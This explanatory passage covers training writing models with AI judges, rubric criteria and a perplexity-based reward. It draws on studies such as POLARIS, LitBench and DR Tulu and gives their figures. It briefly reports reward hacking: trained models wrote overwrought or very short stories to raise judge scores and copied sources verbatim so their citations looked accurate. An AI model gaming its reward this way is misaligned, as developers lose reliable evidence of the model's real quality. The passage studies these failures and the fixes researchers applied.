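Asking one judge many times can even lower its agreement with people. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 write sixteen sets of reasoning for each pair and averaged the verdicts. Agreement fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

A judge may also make the same errors as the model it trains. If neither detects that a character's eye colour has changed, the scores won't penalise the mistake. Some judges also favour AI-written stories, so their scores won't steer the model away from writing like an AI.

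*POLARIS*, which trains a 9-billion-parameter model to write stories, includes a partial test of self-preference. Gemini 3 Flash scored the stories during training and later ranked 14 models' stories in a separate contest. It ranked its own stories fifth and the trained model's third, so it did not simply favour its own writing. But the trained model had just completed 160 training steps on Gemini 3 Flash's scores, so over-optimisation for that judge could also explain its high rank. The project therefore used other models for its main scores and people for a final check.

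### Training on stories and research reports

AI feedback has expanded from choosing between two answers to scoring answers against written criteria, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This has let developers train models on long texts that have no answer key.

For stories, a developer can train a reward model on human choices or use an AI judge directly. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the story people preferred 73% of the time, compared with 78% for reward models trained on 43,827 pairs. But in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), which trained models on short creative texts, direct AI judging generally produced models that wrote better than those trained with a reward model. As with Reddit summaries, the method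 that predicted human choices more accurately did not necessarily train the better model.

*POLARIS* uses direct judging. For each of about 1,400 prompts, the small model wrote five stories, and Gemini 3 Flash scored each one on six strengths, such as character depth, and ten weaknesses, such as predictability. Training then made the higher-scoring stories more likely. Each group also included a human-written story for the same prompt, which usually scored higher than the model's own and so gave it a better example to move towards.

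Over a whole training run, the AI judge rated roughly 7,700 stories of up to 4,000 words for about $60, on top of $400 for computing. If the stories averaged 2,500 words, people would have needed about 1,200 hours to read them, at a cost of nearly $25,000. Training would also have had to pause at each of the 160 steps while people read 48 stories.

Two human annotators confirmed the improvement by rating stories for 60 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. With ties counted as half a win, the trained model won 67.5% of its comparisons with the untrained one and was about level with a model three times its size (51.2%). The uncertainty range for the 67.5% figure was 55% to 80%, and the annotators agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.36).

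The model also learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Early versions optimized for the positive criteria wrote overwrought prose, so the researchers added a penalty for it. Very short stories scored too high because the judge had fewer sentences to fault, so the researchers scaled down their scores. After these changes, the annotators still complained about heavy, jargon-filled language, contradictory details and confusing transitions.

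The model's average score on requests for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words rose from −11.8 to 44.1, compared with 71.4 for human-written stories. The requested stories were two to three times as long as any in training. That result comes from GPT-5.4 alone, and the stories were only 72% as long as requested.

Imitation worked well for Sharma and colleagues but failed here. When the researchers trained the model only to reproduce the human stories, its average score fell from 18.5 to −60.6, and it wrote far past the requested length. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Sharma and colleagues' models imitated a stronger model's answers, whereas this one had fewer than 1,400 human stories by hundreds of authors.

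Feedback also helped after imitation for research reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 16,000 examples of GPT-5 doing research, then used GPT-4.1-mini to score its reports during reinforcement learning. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 31.9 before this training to 53.9 after imitation and 65.6 after feedback, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's commercial research system. The gain from feedback could not have come from the mismatch that Sharma and colleagues found, because the judge was weaker than the teacher.

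The criteria changed during training. At each step, a model read several reports on the same question, along with their source web pages, and wrote new criteria to separate the good reports from the bad. Software discarded any criterion that every report met or every report failed. When the model being trained began to copy passages word for word to make its citations look accurate, new criteria could penalise the copying. This approach scored up to two points higher than keeping the first set of criteria throughout.

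The evidence for DR Tulu is weaker than for *POLARIS* because no readers compared the reports before and after training. People wrote or checked the criteria for the four benchmarks, but AI judges applied them. On one of them, DeepResearch Bench, AI judges ordered reports as experts did only 55% to 71% of the time on average. Shao and colleagues also found that higher training scores did not always go with higher benchmark scores.

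### A reward that needs no judge

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, avoid the judge's biases by rewarding a model for helping to predict what a real author wrote next. They used 30 books published in or after 2024, averaging 139,000 tokens. At each chapter, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model in training reads an outline of the book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one.
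2. It reasons about them and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter.
3. A second model, which does not change during training, measures how predictable the author's actual next chapter is, with and without the plan.
4. The model in training earns a reward if the plan made the chapter more predictable.

The measure of predictability is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the second model is choosing between at each point. The improvement is

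improvement = (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan) × 100

A plan that lowers the real chapter's perplexity from 20 to 19.6 improves it by 2% and earns the full reward of 1. Improvements of 1% to 2% earn 0.9, those from 0.05% to 1% earn 0.5, and anything smaller earns nothing. Before training, the plans made the real chapter slightly less predictable on average (−0.06%).

No judge reads the plan, so the model gains nothing from self-praise or impressive wording. The long text is also fixed, since its author has already written it. Checking a plan against it takes very few extra resources because the researchers already had the second model in memory for another part of the training.

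People who work in creative writing then compared chapters that the unchanged model wrote from different plans. They preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans an estimated 76.5% of the time over chapters written without a plan, and 64.7% of the time over chapters based on an untrained model's plans. The gains were largest for creativity and smallest for characters. Each figure comes from 20 comparisons, each judged once, so the second could easily be due to chance. Chapters from a model trained to imitate the books' text did much worse, mainly because they were repetitive.

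Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in predictability had a rank correlation of 0.33 with people's preferences, so the reward is a rough guide to quality. A plan for a better chapter than the author's would also receive no reward if it went in a different direction. In early trials, raters almost always preferred the author's real chapter to any model's, so this was not yet a practical problem, but it would become one for a model that wrote as well as the authors it learned from.

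*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reuses the method to train models that reason about stories. The reward works only when the next chapter already exists, so developers can use it to train a model to write novels but still need readers or an AI judge to evaluate the finished novels.
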